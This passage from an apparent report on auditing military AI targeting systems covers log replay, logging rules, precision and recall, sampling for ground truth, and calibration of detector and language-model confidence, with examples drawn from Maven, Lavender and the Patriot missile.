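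The third condition is to check completeness separately from integrity. One confirmed violation disproves a claim about every nomination, but proving the claim requires independent evidence about all of them. When a necessary record is lost, Zhao would call the question undecidable and report the loss as a separate failing. That seems right for armed forces too, because treating every lost log as proof of a violation would be unfair to units under fire, and treating every loss as innocent would reward units for losing logs.

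### Running the model again

Replay means running the same model version again on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same output. It can reveal that the wrong model is recorded in the log or that part of the input is missing. Conventional software usually passes this test easily. For example, Zhao reran a small program that scores agent configurations by fixed rules. The rerun used a fresh installation with every component's version specified, and the output was identical byte for byte.

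Language models are harder to replay, even with the right version and inputs. They build an answer one piece of a word at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next piece. When a setting called "temperature" is above 0, the software picks the next piece partly at random, so the record must include the temperature and the seed used to generate the random numbers. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable piece, which should make the answer repeatable.

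Running the same model on the same input often doesn't produce the same output, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting from the right, 4 plus 4 is 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but if "suspected" and "probable" are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and that choice affects the words that follow. An analyst's summary could therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was.

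Engineers can remove this variation by making the server add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes it slower. Verifiable inference methods are meant to let an outsider confirm that a named model produced a given output. In one approach, a checker feeds the recorded answer back through the model and tests whether each word had a plausible probability, which allows for small rounding differences. In another, the server produces a cryptographic proof of its calculation. This can keep the model secret, but producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. For a targeting assistant that writes short summaries, the slower but repeatable server is probably the more practical choice.

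Where exact replay is impossible, an auditor could run the recorded inputs 100 times. For example, suppose the logged summary included the word "suspected". If 98 of the new summaries also include it, the logged one was typical. If only 55 do, whether the analyst saw the word was close to chance, and an auditor who ran a single replay and got a match would have missed this.

Replay also requires the model to be available. If the Pentagon's vendors remove Claude from Maven, an auditor could rerun past calls only if somebody had kept that version and the software around it. A second stored copy of the original exchange is a partial substitute. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model company's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one was identical to the record in their ledger. Such a match confirms what the model returned, but it can't show what the model would have returned if given a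 corrected file.

A successful replay says nothing about whether the output was true, since a model can repeat the same mistake perfectly.

### Civilian logging rules

The EU AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for AI logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help to find situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to monitor it after sale, and to monitor its operation. Zhao says the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

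These purposes don't specify most of the fields a record must contain. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted face. For those systems, *Article 12* requires logs of the input data that led to a match and of the people who verified the result. These logs would help an auditor find false matches but not people the system missed, because inputs that produced no match need not be logged.

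*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that the current practice of logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The invented record has some of the same weakness, since it shows that an analyst deleted a word but leaves the reason blank.

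None of this binds a military targeting system. The Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The drafters excluded them partly because they considered public international law the more appropriate framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. A supplier may still have to build Article 12 logging for civilian customers whose uses count as high-risk. An armed force that buys the same product could then ask for the logging in its contract.

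An international standard may eventually fill in some of the detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* says it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. Zhao reports that it was still a final draft in September 2026 and had entered that stage's current step on 28 August. Publication may therefore be close or may already have happened. A European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. Armed forces could adopt either standard voluntarily, but a common format for events would not by itself provide a second writer.

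### Storage, broken links and security

Text logs take little storage. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the second ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times their size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version.

Video takes up more storage than text. At an assumed 5 megabits per second, an hour of footage takes up 2.25 gigabytes, as much as 45,000 text records of 50 kilobytes each. At that rate, the more than four million hours of Middle East footage that the Pentagon had by 2019 would fill at least nine petabytes. Keeping only the clips used for nominations would cut the amount sharply, but an auditor could not then find vehicles the detector missed. Also keeping a random sample of the remaining footage would let the auditor check for missed vehicles and would need only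 modest extra storage. Keeping only the fingerprints of that footage would not be enough, because the auditor could use them to confirm a clip but not to recreate one.

Combat also breaks the links a central log depends on. The data link on Vincennes was off for 28 seconds of an encounter that lasted about seven minutes. A workstation or drone can keep its own hash chain while disconnected and send the entries later. Even a weak connection can usually carry the latest chain value, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, and sending it promptly leaves little time to change earlier entries undetected. Numbering the entries consecutively would reveal gaps in what arrives. Clock differences also matter, because half a minute between two devices could make an approval appear to come before the evidence for it. None of this helps if the device is destroyed before it sends anything.

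The strongest military objection is probably security. An enemy who obtained a complete set of target records would learn which places are under observation, how old the pictures are and what the detector misses. Someone who knew that the system hides boxes scoring below 0.60 could test camouflage until a vehicle scored 0.59. Keeping all the records in one archive also means they could all be stolen from one place.

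Armed forces can reduce the risk by keeping the sensitive contents on the classified systems that produced them and giving an outside office only the chain values and times. Short entries still need extra protection. If an entry can only be "approved" or "rejected", anyone holding its fingerprint can compute the fingerprint of each word and see which one matches. The system should therefore add a long random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention.

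Not every field in a record has to be secret. The published version of the Vincennes investigation omits most of the crew's names and nearly all of the rules of engagement. It keeps the timeline, with altitudes, speeds and console actions, so an outside reader can compare what the crew reported with what the radar recorded.

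## Showing how often the model is right

A complete record shows what a model returned. To determine whether the output was right, an auditor has to compare it with ground truth, the independently established fact about what was there. A detector can flag a real target (a true positive), flag something else (a false positive), miss a real target (a false negative) or correctly leave something else unflagged (a true negative). Public claims usually reduce these four counts to one percentage, often with no indication of which counts went into it.

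### Precision, recall and base rates

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the model flags. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
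|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%. Eleven of every 13 alarms are false, even though the detector goes wrong on only one non-target in 20, because there are 99 times as many non-targets as targets. The share of real targets among all the objects is the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

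precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The same detector has a precision of 67% at a base rate of 10%, and 95% at a base rate of 50%. A developer who tests it on pictures, half of which contain tanks, could therefore accurately report 95% precision, while a unit using it to search open country could find that its precision is 15%. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which means 10 false alarms instead of 495.

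Strictly, "accuracy" is the share of all objects that the model classified correctly. In the illustration it is 9,495 out of 10,000, or 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as discerning objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", a description that would also fit the detector in the illustration.

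A photograph has no definite number of non-targets, so testers often count false alarms per unit of area instead. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review in The Economist of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the system was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false alarms. The precision depends on how many correct detections the system made in the same area. It would be 90% with 9,000 correct detections and about 9% with 100.

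A detector with low precision can still be useful. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but that in one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. If an analyst checks every detection, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. It does far more harm if people act on detections without checking them.

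### How many cases to check

Auditors estimate all these rates from samples, and a perfect score on a small sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, the auditor can therefore rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, if an auditor finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Supporting a claim of at most one error in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

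Recall is harder to establish when targets are rare. In the illustration, the detector missed 10 targets among 9,415 unflagged objects. An auditor who checked 300 of those objects would probably find none of the 10, but would have to allow that as many as 1% of the unflagged objects, or 94, were targets, in which case recall could be as low as 49%. One way around this is to drive some of the force's own vehicles through the area and count how many the detector finds, though an enemy will hide its vehicles better.

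The arithmetic also requires the cases to be independent. Three hundred frames from one drone video may show the same truck 300 times, which makes them closer to one case than to 300.

### The published figures for Maven

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse in snow. Before relying on the comparison, an auditor would want to know whether 60% means recall or precision, how many objects the tests included, and whether the analysts had the same images and as much time as Maven.

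The gap also doesn't show that analysts would do better without Maven. If both figures are recall, and Maven's misses are independent of the analysts' misses, a team using both would find about 94% of the objects. If Maven finds only objects that the analysts also find, the team would still find 84%.

An even older "60%" dates from Maven's first field trial in the Middle East in December 2017. According to a report reposted by UAS Vision, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days. Just over a week into the trial, after a handful of updates, that had risen to around 80%. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives the 80% figure, crediting Defense One.

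In 2026 the 60% figure appeared again, as a result from the Iran war. A Developments Today article on the Minab strike puts Maven's "overall targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign" at about 60%, compared with 84% for experienced analysts working on the same target sets, and says Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions. It gives no test, sample or source for these figures. The article probably reused the pair of figures in the 2024 report, since a new test in a different war with newer models would be unlikely to produce the same pair.

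The meaning of the numbers also changed as publications repeated them. The 2024 figure was for identifying objects, but Developments Today takes it to mean that two in five targets contained errors serious enough to affect the strike, which no test of image labels could show. The explanation for the low figure varies by source. The Economist's review gives a 30% success rate for the Philippines, Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* associates "below 30 per cent" with desert terrain such as western Iraq, and Developments Today attributes it to poor light, cloud and countermeasures.

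The 60% figure is no evidence of how accurate Maven was in Iran, though nothing here suggests that Maven did better there. Three articles that give the figure may all be relying on the same old test. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argues that outsiders need concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable to tell whether the military is moving too fast.

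### The 90% figure for Lavender

The Israeli army reportedly used a sample check to decide how much to rely on a system called Lavender. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it identified affiliation with Hamas with 90% accuracy, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man.

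The Israeli outlet Ynet also reports the sampling and the 90% figure. Its quotations closely resemble those in +972 Magazine, so it is probably repeating the same interviews rather than confirming them.

Checking a random sample of the system's own output is statistically reasonable. Because the staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already selected, the 90% is a precision figure and doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. If the sample was 300 people with 30 errors, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. +972 Magazine reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the sampled rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 would have been errors, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 5,200. Yet the false-positive rate, the share of non-militants wrongly marked, would have been under 0.2%, because nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents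 are not militants.

The sampled rate may not have applied for long. A senior officer, B., told the magazine that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough targets. Lowering a threshold usually lowers precision, because it adds people the system rated less likely to be operatives. B. also said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then began to return police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers.

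The accuracy figure depends on the definition of a correct identification as much as on the sample. +972 Magazine reports 90% accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas, but later treats the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, a narrower group than its affiliates. Suppose 270 of 300 sampled people are affiliated with Hamas, but 45 of those 270 are police or civil defence workers. The model's precision is then 90% for affiliation with Hamas and 75% for membership of its military wing.

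Checking names may also miss the error that B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Lavender could correctly identify the militant, and the strike would still kill the person carrying his phone.

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch (2024) believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool learns from a set of known or suspected militants and a much larger set of unlabeled people. Human Rights Watch notes that an unlabeled person could be a civilian or an unidentified militant, so the developers cannot calculate a false-positive rate directly from such data. They would need a separate sample in which someone had established who the civilians were.

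The Israeli military rejects most of this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. In a later statement to the Washington Post, reprinted by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that its tools had if anything "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Testing that claim would require error rates from before and after the tools were introduced.

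The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, but the 90% figure depends on anonymous sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. An auditor with access would first ask who chose the sample, what evidence the checkers used, and how they counted people they could not classify.

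### Why combat gives poor ground truth

Testers on a range know what is in their pictures because they put it there. In war, someone has to find out, usually from the air and often after a strike. Battle damage assessment can confirm from a picture that the bomb hit the building and the roof fell in, but the picture seldom shows who was inside or what they were doing. The strike may also have destroyed the documents or equipment that would have settled the question.

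Unresolved cases can change the score a great deal. Suppose a unit strikes 60 of the 585 objects the detector flagged. Later evidence confirms that 50 were military and 4 were civilian, and leaves 6 unresolved. If the unit counts every strike without proof of error as correct, it scores 56 out of 60, or 93%. If it counts only confirmed cases as correct, it scores 83%. An honest report would give all three counts. Either way, the score covers only the flagged objects that people chose to strike, and nobody has gone back to check the other 525.

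American forces had the same problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when they used Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scuds. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* reports that the official success rate later fell from 100% during the war to 96%, 80%, 70% and finally 52%. The Army had high confidence in only 25%.

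Some of the early optimism came from Patriot's own computer. The missile explodes near its target, and the computer recorded a "probable kill" if the explosion took place near where it had calculated the target should be. According to the committee, the computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. Crews also fired at least 45% of the 158 missiles at debris or false targets. The computer scored each explosion against its own estimate of where the Scud was, so the score could not show that the estimate was wrong.

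Searches on the ground should have corrected this. Richard Davis, a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee why they did not (Davis, 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*). An Army laboratory assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found warhead damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. The analysis relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after people had filled in the crater. One photograph in the draft report, supposedly of a disabled warhead, showed a fuel tank.

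GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of Patriot engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16% had weaker support, such as radar data showing that the two missiles came close. GAO found that the Army had not collected the data needed to determine how well Patriot performed, so the other engagements cannot all be counted as failures.

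The critics couldn't prove their case either. A professor who argued that Patriot had destroyed no warheads relied heavily on 140 television videos, and GAO (1992), in a separate review, reported that experts considered such footage unreliable for counting hits and misses. A Scud travelled tens of metres between two frames, while a Patriot had to explode within a few metres of it. Wreckage could also mislead. The House committee noted that some Scuds broke up and landed as duds when no Patriot had engaged them, and that the Army would have cited this as evidence of success if a Patriot had.

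The measured success rate also depended on the definition of success. The Patriot project manager counted an engagement as successful if the warhead was diverted outside the protected area, while an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

The Army said in its defence that it had collected the best data it could in a war. That seems fair to the crews, but it also means that armed forces have to decide what evidence to collect before the fighting starts. The problem went beyond one missile. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), on the air campaign, found that many claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about advanced aircraft and guided weapons were overstated, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

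For a targeting model, an auditor could draw a random sample of nominations before anyone decides which to strike. Analysts who don't know the model's label would investigate each one, using sources the model never received. The sample would include rejected candidates, so it would not depend on what the commander chose to attack. This takes drones and analysts away from other work, and a commander may not want to use them to investigate places nobody intends to hit. Some cases would also remain unresolved for months. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) accept that ground truth for deployed systems may come late or never. They propose that auditors estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, and include the uncertainty in that estimate, instead of relying on a fixed score.

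### Changed conditions

A success rate measured correctly in one place may not hold in another. The Economist's review of Manson's book reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

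An average can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in desert and 30% of the time in snow. On a test set of 900 desert pictures and 100 snow pictures, it scores 88.5%. If a unit then uses the same detector through a northern winter, where the proportions are reversed, it scores 36.5%. Auditors should therefore ask for results by terrain, season, sensor and type of object, with the number of cases in each group, because a group of only ten cases supports hardly any conclusion.

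Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make the same demand in general terms in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. Anyone who claims that a system is robust should name the system, the behaviour it will maintain and the conditions under which it will maintain it. For example, evidence that a classifier works with a given amount of image noise does not show that it works in fog. The researchers derived 44 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies and a survey of 128 practitioners, but nobody has yet tried the set in a real audit.

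Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and they doubt that simulations can reproduce one. Testing the model where it will be used is a better guide. The unit runs the model on its live drone feed but hides the output from the people planning strikes, while other analysts label the same footage independently. This gives both the local base rate and the model's local errors. The analysts' labels are imperfect too, so someone should re-examine every disagreement. Otherwise, a vehicle that the model found and the analysts missed would count as a false alarm.

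New versions also need new tests, because an accuracy figure from one week may describe a model that nobody is running the next. Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The Economist's review says that Maven's developers cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine.

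Waiting for a full evaluation would have delayed help to Ukraine, and armed forces will again have to choose between delay and incomplete testing. One compromise is to keep a fixed set of a few thousand local images and test every new version on it before release, which takes hours rather than months. The developers must not train on those images, or the score will mostly measure how well the model has memorized them. Until a version has also passed a live test, the unit could use it only to point out objects for analysts to examine.

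### Scoring summaries and other text

Auditors can score some uses of a language model the way they would score a detector. If the model lists radar stations, the auditor can compare its list with the stations that exist. A summary has no ready-made list of facts to compare it with, so the auditor has to make one.

To measure something like precision, a checker splits the summary into single statements and marks each as supported by, contradicted by or absent from the document it cites. To measure something like recall, an analyst who has not seen the summary reads the whole file and lists the facts that any summary must include. The score is the share of those facts that the summary contains. The analyst makes the list before seeing the summary because someone who reads a fluent summary first may not notice what it leaves out.

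Suppose a summary of the file on a suspected barracks makes 20 statements, 19 of them supported, and includes 7 of the 8 essential facts. It scores 95% for support and 88% for completeness. Those scores would be the same even if the missing fact were that a clinic had moved into the building. Auditors should therefore set separate limits for critical omissions, so that many correct dates and grid references can't make up for them.

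The role statement for the imaginary summariser allows at most 1 unsupported statement in 200. To show that the summariser meets this limit, testers would need to check about 600 statements and find no errors. They would need more if the statements came from only 30 summaries, since one misread document can cause several errors at once. The role statement also says that the summariser must never omit a document contradicting the target's stated function. No sample can prove this, because even if testers plant a contradicting document in each of 300 files and the summariser mentions every one, it may still omit about 1 in 100.

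Two checkers should score some of the same statements, because people disagree about what counts as support. The percentage of statements they agree on can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If each checker marked 95% of statements as supported, choosing them at random, the two would still agree on 90.5% of statements. Agreement of 95% is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

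A second language model could check the summaries far more cheaply, and may be the only affordable way to check thousands a day. But it might miss the same kinds of errors the first model makes, especially if the same company trained both. Before relying on its scores, an auditor would need to compare them with human judgements on a random sample and measure the checker's precision and recall in finding errors.

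## Checking whether stated confidence can be believed

An error rate describes a whole batch of outputs, but an analyst looking at one yellow box wants to know how likely that box is to contain a vehicle. Many models attach a number to each output that seems to give this probability. In the invented record of nomination N-417, the detector's highest-scoring box had a confidence score of 0.91. An auditor has to find out whether boxes with that score contain vehicles 91% of the time.

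A detector's raw score is not the probability that its label is correct, even if the score lies between 0 and 1. The detector typically computes an unbounded number z for a label, then converts it to that range with a fixed formula, such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This formula turns a z of 2.2 into 0.90 whether or not 90% of detections with that score are correct. The score also isn't adjusted for how common the object is locally, so the same picture gets the same score in a tank park and in open country.

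Confidence is harder to check in language models because, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a model can word one answer in many ways, and training on human preferences often distorts the probabilities it assigns to words. Users often just ask the model how sure it is, but the figure it gives is more generated text. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure, but the probabilities it uses to pick "heads" or "tails" don't match it.

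### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every score s, a fraction s of the outputs with that score are correct. To check this, an auditor sorts past outputs into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score with the fraction that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the mean score on the horizontal axis and the fraction correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

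Suppose a detector made 1,000 detections. In one bin, 600 have a mean score of 0.9 and 80% are correct. In the other, 400 have a mean score of 0.6 and 55% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = (600/1,000) × |0.9 − 0.8| + (400/1,000) × |0.6 − 0.55| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

The ECE depends on how the auditor draws the bins. If 75% of the 400 had been correct, the ECE would be 0.12, but putting all 1,000 detections in a single bin would reduce it to 0, because the mean score and the share correct would both be 0.78.

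The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table compares the illustrative detector, assuming every detection has its bin's mean score, with two altered versions.

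| Scores shown | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.64 |
| Corrected to 0.80 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 on every detection | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The version in the last row is perfectly calibrated, since 700 of the 1,000 detections are correct, but it is useless for deciding which boxes to check first. An auditor should therefore ask for a measure of ranking as well as ECE.

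A model can also be well calibrated on average but dangerously overconfident about some types of site. Suppose it labels 1,000 buildings as military, each with a score of 0.90, and 900 of the labels are correct. The scores are then perfectly calibrated overall. Of these buildings, 960 look like ordinary compounds, and the model is right about 888 of them. The other 40 look like schools or hospitals, and it is right about only 12, or 30%, despite the stated confidence of 90%. To find this, an audit has to check calibration separately for protected types of site, with enough cases of each.

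A model can be calibrated within every group and still treat the groups differently. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false-positive rates differed by race, and the developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups. Both can be true when base rates differ. Suppose a model scores each vehicle's probability of being military as either 0.8 or 0.2, flags those scored 0.8, and is calibrated in two districts of 1,000 vehicles each. If it gives 0.8 to 500 vehicles in one district, it flags 100 of the 500 civilian vehicles there, or 20%. If it gives 0.8 to only 100 in the other, it flags 20 of the 740 civilian vehicles, or about 3%. An auditor has to decide beforehand whether the model must have calibrated scores or equal false-positive rates.

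### Recalibration and changed conditions

Recalibration uses cases with known answers to correct raw scores. The simplest method uses the reliability diagram as a lookup table, so a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.80. Temperature scaling divides every z by the same constant. Dividing by 2 turns a z of 2.2 into 1.1, which lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function that maps raw scores to observed frequencies.

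These methods change what the scores mean but do little or nothing to help the detector find objects. They can also change which boxes a platform shows. If a platform hides boxes that score below 0.60 and recalibration lowers the scores of 400 boxes from 0.60 to 0.55, those boxes disappear unless someone lowers the threshold too.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured how well such corrections work on corrupted data. They trained two detectors on city driving scenes, one using cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They fitted the corrections on ordinary data, then tested the detectors on data with ten kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity. The table gives the calibration error when each class of object has its own isotonic correction.

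| Detector | Ordinary data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, raw scores | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, recalibrated | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar, raw scores | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar, recalibrated | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Recalibration still helped under corruption, but the lidar detector's error almost quadrupled from its corrected level. The researchers' own method, which also adjusts for how unfamiliar each object is to the detector, reduced the errors on corrupted data only slightly, to 7.2% and 6.9%. A single correction for all classes left the camera detector's error at 7.5% even on ordinary data, so that detector must have been miscalibrated differently for different classes.

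Military detectors may behave differently from these, but the difficulty is general. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a detector in a new setting can become overconfident or underconfident, that this can vary by class and region, and that recalibrating is hard without labelled examples from the new setting. A well-calibrated detector can also still perform poorly. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in earlier tests on foggy street scenes, recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less well. The published figures for Maven discussed above cover only accuracy, so they can't show whether its confidence scores are reliable in any weather.

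### Language models that state their confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the true age. For one year either side, they stated 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years either side, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. A model well calibrated on easy files could therefore be badly overconfident on contested ones.

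Models differ a great deal in how far their stated confidence can be believed. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five models scored worse than this, while the best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

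Newer models can still be overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it could probably settle. It forecast an average 62% chance of solving each of the 87 valid ones, but solved 10% of them. Its forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, since it solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

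Answering questions about documents is closer to preparing a target file. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial papers. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more, its stated confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in that range when the folder held only relevant papers, but somewhat overconfident when the folder also held irrelevant ones. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

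Calibration may depend more on the kind of material than on the model, as *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found for models that check text for unsupported statements. A contractor's calibration results on other documents are therefore weak evidence of calibration on target files. GPT-6 Sol gave at least 0.9 confidence to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47).

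*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes using stated confidence only to divide outputs into groups, then having people check a random sample from each group. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 summaries have high stated confidence and 1,000 have low. If checkers find errors in 6% of the high-confidence sample and 40% of the low-confidence sample, the estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 40%, or 9.4%. This estimate is valid even if the model's stated percentages are meaningless.

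### The words intelligence analysts use

Intelligence analysts usually express probability in words. The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "likely" or "probable" as 55–80% and "very likely" or "highly probable" as 80–95%. Ordinary usage is fairly close. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of how people interpret such words and gives averages of 68% for "probable", 85% for "very likely" and 90% for "highly probable".

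The directive distinguishes confidence from probability. An analyst's "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that an event has only a 30% chance, or low confidence in an estimate of 85% because it depends on one doubtful source. A detector's "85% confidence" doesn't measure the quality of evidence or reasoning, and an officer used to intelligence reports could easily misread it.

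Language models can add errors when they translate between words and numbers. In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), some models occasionally reversed the scale and treated higher numbers as less likely. An auditor could test a summariser by planting each of the directive's terms in a file and checking that the same term, or one from the same range, appears in the summary.

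### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of correcting a score. Suppose a unit wants a probability of 90% and has 99 local pictures whose contents it has verified. For each picture, the software computes a misfit, which is 1 minus the model's score for the true label. The 90th smallest misfit becomes the cut-off. If it is 0.75, the set for a new picture includes every label with a score of at least 0.25. For an object scored 0.55 for truck, 0.30 for bus and 0.15 for tank, the set is "truck or bus".

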